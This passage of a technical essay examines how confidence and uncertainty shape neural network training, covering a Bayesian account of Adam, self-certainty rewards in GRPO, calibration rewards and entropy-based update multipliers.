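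$$\Delta w = \eta\,\frac{\langle g\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle g^2\rangle}}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient for that weight, signed so that following it improves the fit, and the angle brackets are running averages. If a weight's recent gradients have all been 1, the fraction is 1. If they have alternated between 2 and −1, it is only about 0.3, so inconsistent gradients lead to smaller changes.

Aitchison (2018), in *Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods*, derives this rule from a Kalman filter. The filter tracks the best value of one weight and treats the gradients as noisy readings of it. The best value drifts because the other weights keep changing during training. If $s$ is the variance of the filter's belief about the weight, each gradient updates both the belief and the weight:

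$$s_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1/s + g^2}, \qquad \Delta w = s_{\text{new}}\,g$$

The step size $s$ is the variance of the filter's estimate of the weight, so a weight whose best value is less certain moves further for the same gradient. Each gradient lowers this variance by about $s^2g^2$, and drift raises it by $\eta^2$. When the two changes balance, $s$ is about $\eta/\sqrt{\langle g^2\rangle}$, which is Adam's step size. Earlier Bayesian accounts gave the mean squared gradient instead of its square root, and could match Adam only after a modification.

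When gradients are small, the filter's prior limits the variance, so the step size becomes constant, as in SGD. With the paper's typical settings, a weight whose gradients are usually about 0.1 gets a step size of 0.00099, close to SGD's constant 0.001, whereas Adam would use 0.01. A weight whose gradients are usually about 10 gets a step size of 0.000095, close to Adam's 0.0001.

Standard optimizers therefore match the filter only at its two extremes. The derivation assumes a simple bowl-shaped loss, ignores correlations between weights, and approximates the curvature of the loss with the squared gradient. Adam doesn't store a probability distribution for any weight. It can behave as though it were tracking uncertainty, but its formula doesn't establish that it is. Aitchison built an optimizer that does track the variance, and its accuracy on new images was competitive with SGD's.

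Even if the Bayesian reading is right, this uncertainty concerns individual weights, and each weight contributes to predictions about many subjects, so the optimizer has no variance for "Canberra". In Adam, halving every gradient halves both the average gradient and its divisor, which leaves the step unchanged. A confidence multiplier therefore matters mainly when it treats some examples differently from others.

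### Confidence as the reward

After learning to predict text, many models learn from rewards. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers the same question several times. Each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and the software compares it with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

This quantity, the advantage, resembles a reward prediction error. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For math problems, the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

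Some methods replace correctness with the model's confidence, so that training needs no answer key. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, use the negative of the average token entropy:

$$r = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the mathematics competition AIME 2024 rose from 11.0% to 27.0%. Rewarding only the correct answer format raised it to 15.6%, so most of the gain was not about formatting. However, the model had trained on the same 30 problems, without their answers. On GSM8K, the one benchmark with separate training and test problems, its accuracy rose only from 90.6% to 91.1%, slightly less than with the format reward. Mistral-7B had more room to improve on GSM8K and went from 38.1% to 49.2%, compared with 39.3% for the format reward.

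Intuitor, a method from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewards self-certainty, which measures how far the token probabilities are from uniform:

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t)$$

Here KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and $U$ gives every token the same probability. With only two possible tokens, an even split scores 0 and a split of 0.99 to 0.01 scores 1.6. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, close to the 63.6% from training with the correct answers. On a programming test outside the training material, accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with correct mathematics answers resulted in 8.5%.

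*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), gives two conditions under which rewarding a model for certainty can improve it. The model must already give good solutions a useful share of its probability, and its confidence must be related to correctness. Training then draws out abilities that the model already has. But nothing in the reward keeps confidence related to correctness. If the model is most certain when it wrongly answers "Sydney", training makes that answer more likely and the model more certain of it.

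Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* that this problem can be severe. They trained three small models with Intuitor, and all three improved at first and then got worse. In the runs they report for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell to zero. Prabhudesai and colleagues had seen accuracy and confidence rise together during training, so confidence can track accuracy for a while before the two diverge. Stopping training when accuracy peaks avoids the collapse, but finding the peak requires problems with known answers, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

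Lu and colleagues also tried rewarding certainty on only some of the tokens. When they rewarded the most certain tenth, performance rose quickly and then fell steeply, while rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the improvement. Their method sorts each answer's tokens by certainty and compares answers at several points in this ranking. An answer earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others. Across 12 benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.2% at the end of this training, compared with 34.5% at Intuitor's best checkpoint. This reward is harder to earn, but it still comes entirely from the model's own probabilities, so a model that is consistently certain of a wrong answer can earn it.

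Intuitor's advantage is the same as the teaching signal that Guggenmos and colleagues proposed for people, except that Intuitor divides by the standard deviation. In both, confidence replaces the reward error instead of weighting it, so it does not act as precision.

### Confidence as something to get right

A second group of methods keeps the answer key and trains the model to state its confidence accurately. In Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model reasons, answers, and writes a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

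$$r = c - (q-c)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward simplifies to

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The first term is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, and the second is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right. A model that is right 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.49 if its stated confidence is 70% and 0.40 if it is 100%.

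The choice of penalty matters because a logarithmic one can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than the model's best guess. A best guess with a 30% chance of being right, reported at 30% confidence, would earn about −0.31 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, reported at zero confidence, would earn 0.

On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, the model trained with the new reward had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training for correctness. Accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six other tests, ordinary training raised the original model's calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while the new reward lowered it to 0.21. A separate model trained to judge the answers reached 0.24, so much of this improvement was possible without changing how the answering model learned.

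Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, use a reward of $2q-q^2$ for correct answers and $-q^2$ for wrong ones, which is the same formula written differently. With training, calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of the model's errors that came with a confidence above 70% fell from 89% to 4%.

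The second way of writing the reward shows that stated confidence also affects how much reward depends on being right. The difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer is $2q$, which is 1.8 at 90% confidence and 0.2 at 10%. The reward also depends on $q$ when the outcome is the same, so it trains the model to choose a better confidence score as well as a better answer. Greater confidence makes the difference in reward larger, whereas a Kalman filter that is surer of its estimate should learn more slowly.

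### Confidence as a multiplier

In a third group, an outside check still decides which answers are good, and confidence scales the size of the update. Of the three groups, only this one has the form of precision weighting.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEED-GRPO*, calculate the semantic entropy of the model's answers to each question, then multiply every advantage for that question by a function of it:

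$$\hat{A}_i = A_i \cdot f\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{\text{SE}}{\text{SE}_{\max}}\right)$$

The function falls as entropy rises, so the model learns less from questions it answers inconsistently. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 54.7% on five mathematics benchmarks over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The baseline method, Dr. GRPO, averaged 51.4%.

It is doubtful that the multiplier caused this gain. The default setting was a linear function with $\alpha = 0.02$. If this function subtracts its input from one, even a question with the maximum entropy would have its updates reduced by only 2%. Longer training is another possible cause. After 384 steps, SEED-GRPO scored 40.0% on AIME and 81.4% on MATH, while the baseline scored 43.3% and 80.0% after 400 steps. A SEED-GRPO run of 928 steps reached 46.7% and 83.0%.

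Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, apply a multiplier to each token instead of each question. The weight of token $t$ depends on the entropy $\tilde{H}$ of all the tokens up to that point, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$w_t = \exp\!\left(-\alpha\sum_{s=1}^{t}\tilde{H}_s\right)$$

One version uses these weights only for answers that did worse than the group's average, so that good answers keep their full effect. Because the entropies add up, the weight also depends heavily on a token's position. At the average entropy early in one run, with $\alpha = 0.5$, the 100th token would have a weight of 0.23 and the 200th a weight of 0.05, even if the model were equally sure of both.

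A 3-billion-parameter model scored 84.6% on GSM8K after training with either this version or ordinary GRPO. It had also scored 84.6% before training, although Chawla and colleagues lowered that baseline to 83.1% to allow for differences in prompt format. They emphasize that rewards varied 3.6 times less during training than with ordinary GRPO. In a model half the size, however, rewards varied about twice as much. The variances they report for ordinary GRPO are also identical to four decimal places in both models, which suggests that at least one is wrong. The results come from one random seed and one benchmark, so they are weak evidence that the weighting makes training more stable.

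A multiplier can also work in the opposite direction. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, studied fine-tuning, in which a trained model learns from new example texts and often loses some of its general abilities. They multiply each token's loss by the entropy of the model's prediction:

$$L = -\sum_t \tilde{H}_t \log p_{y_t}$$

In the Canberra example, the weight would be about 0.07 for the confident model, 0.23 for the torn one and 1 for the one that was unsure among 20 cities. The push toward Canberra would fall from 0.95 to 0.06 in the confident model but stay at 0.95 in the last one.

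Diao and colleagues tested this on three models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. After the models were trained on mathematics this way, their average scores on general tests fell by 1.0 to 3.9 points, compared with 3.2 to 6.0 after ordinary fine-tuning. Their mathematics scores were within about a point of those from ordinary fine-tuning. In a pilot experiment, ignoring tokens with both low entropy and low probability nearly eliminated the forgetting. Diao and colleagues call these tokens "confident conflicts" because the model put most of its probability on other tokens.

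This is the best evidence in the group that such a weight matters, since removing particular updates clearly changed what the models retained. But the weight will also make a model slow to give up a confident false belief, because it depends only on how sure the model is and protects the belief equally whether the model or the training text is wrong.

### The direction of the multiplier

In a Kalman filter, the learning rate rises with uncertainty about the current estimate and falls with noise in the readings. A multiplier based on a model's uncertainty should therefore increase learning when the uncertainty comes from ignorance and reduce learning when it comes from noisy feedback.

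| Method | Updates when the model is unsure | What the uncertainty would have to represent |
|---|---|---|
| Diao and colleagues | Larger | Ignorance |
| SEED-GRPO | Smaller | Noise in the reward |
| Chawla and colleagues | Smaller, for poor answers in one version | Noise from sampling tokens |

Chen and colleagues justify the smaller updates by saying that rewards may be noisy on questions the model can't yet solve reliably. This is partly right, because a model that is guessing may reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which the reward would then strengthen. But the software checks each answer against a known solution, so its check of the answer is as reliable for hard questions as for easy ones. When a model gives six different answers to a solvable problem, the most natural explanation is ignorance, which should speed up learning.

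SEED-GRPO's multiplier could not reflect a bad answer key either. If someone replaced the correct answer to a question with a wrong one, the model's first set of answers would be just as varied, so the multiplier would stay the same, whereas a real estimate of the reward's reliability would have to fall.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Uncertainty*, offer a different reason for reducing updates when a model is unsure. They prove that, for a model choosing its own tokens, the average squared size of the gradient at the logits, before the advantage multiplies it, is

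$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

This comes to 0.095 for the confident model in the Canberra example, 0.5 for the torn one and 0.95 for the one unsure among 20 cities. The order differs from next-token training because the confident model would nearly always generate "Sydney" rather than "Canberra", and training on "Sydney" barely changes its logits.

Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore tends to make larger updates when a model is unsure, even without a term designed to do this. Wang and colleagues consider these updates noisy and reverse the tendency with a multiplier that is higher for confident steps, so confident successes and confident mistakes both have more effect. Their method also adds a reward bonus for actions that leave the model more certain at the next step.

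This suggests that multipliers with opposite directions could both help simply by limiting the largest updates, whether or not they track reliability. Diao and colleagues reduce the gradients from confident conflicts, which are the largest at the logits in fine-tuning. The other methods reduce those from uncertain choices, which are on average the largest in reinforcement learning. An experimenter could compare each multiplier with a rule that shrinks large updates by the same amount but ignores confidence. A more direct test would be to corrupt the rewards for one type of question and see whether the weight on those questions falls.

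People designed all of these multipliers, choosing the measure of uncertainty, the direction of its effect and constants such as $\alpha$. The training software applies the result. Kendall and Gal's network comes closer to setting its own precision because it learns the variance that weights its errors, but people still wrote the loss that uses the variance this way. Foucault and Meyniel's small recurrent networks developed their own precision signal, but it did not change their weights.

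The same limit applies to a language model released with fixed weights. If the model is 95% sure that Australia's capital is Sydney and a user corrects it, the model may answer "Canberra" while the correction remains in its input. In a new conversation without the correction, it will again be 95% sure of Sydney, however much confidence it had in the user.
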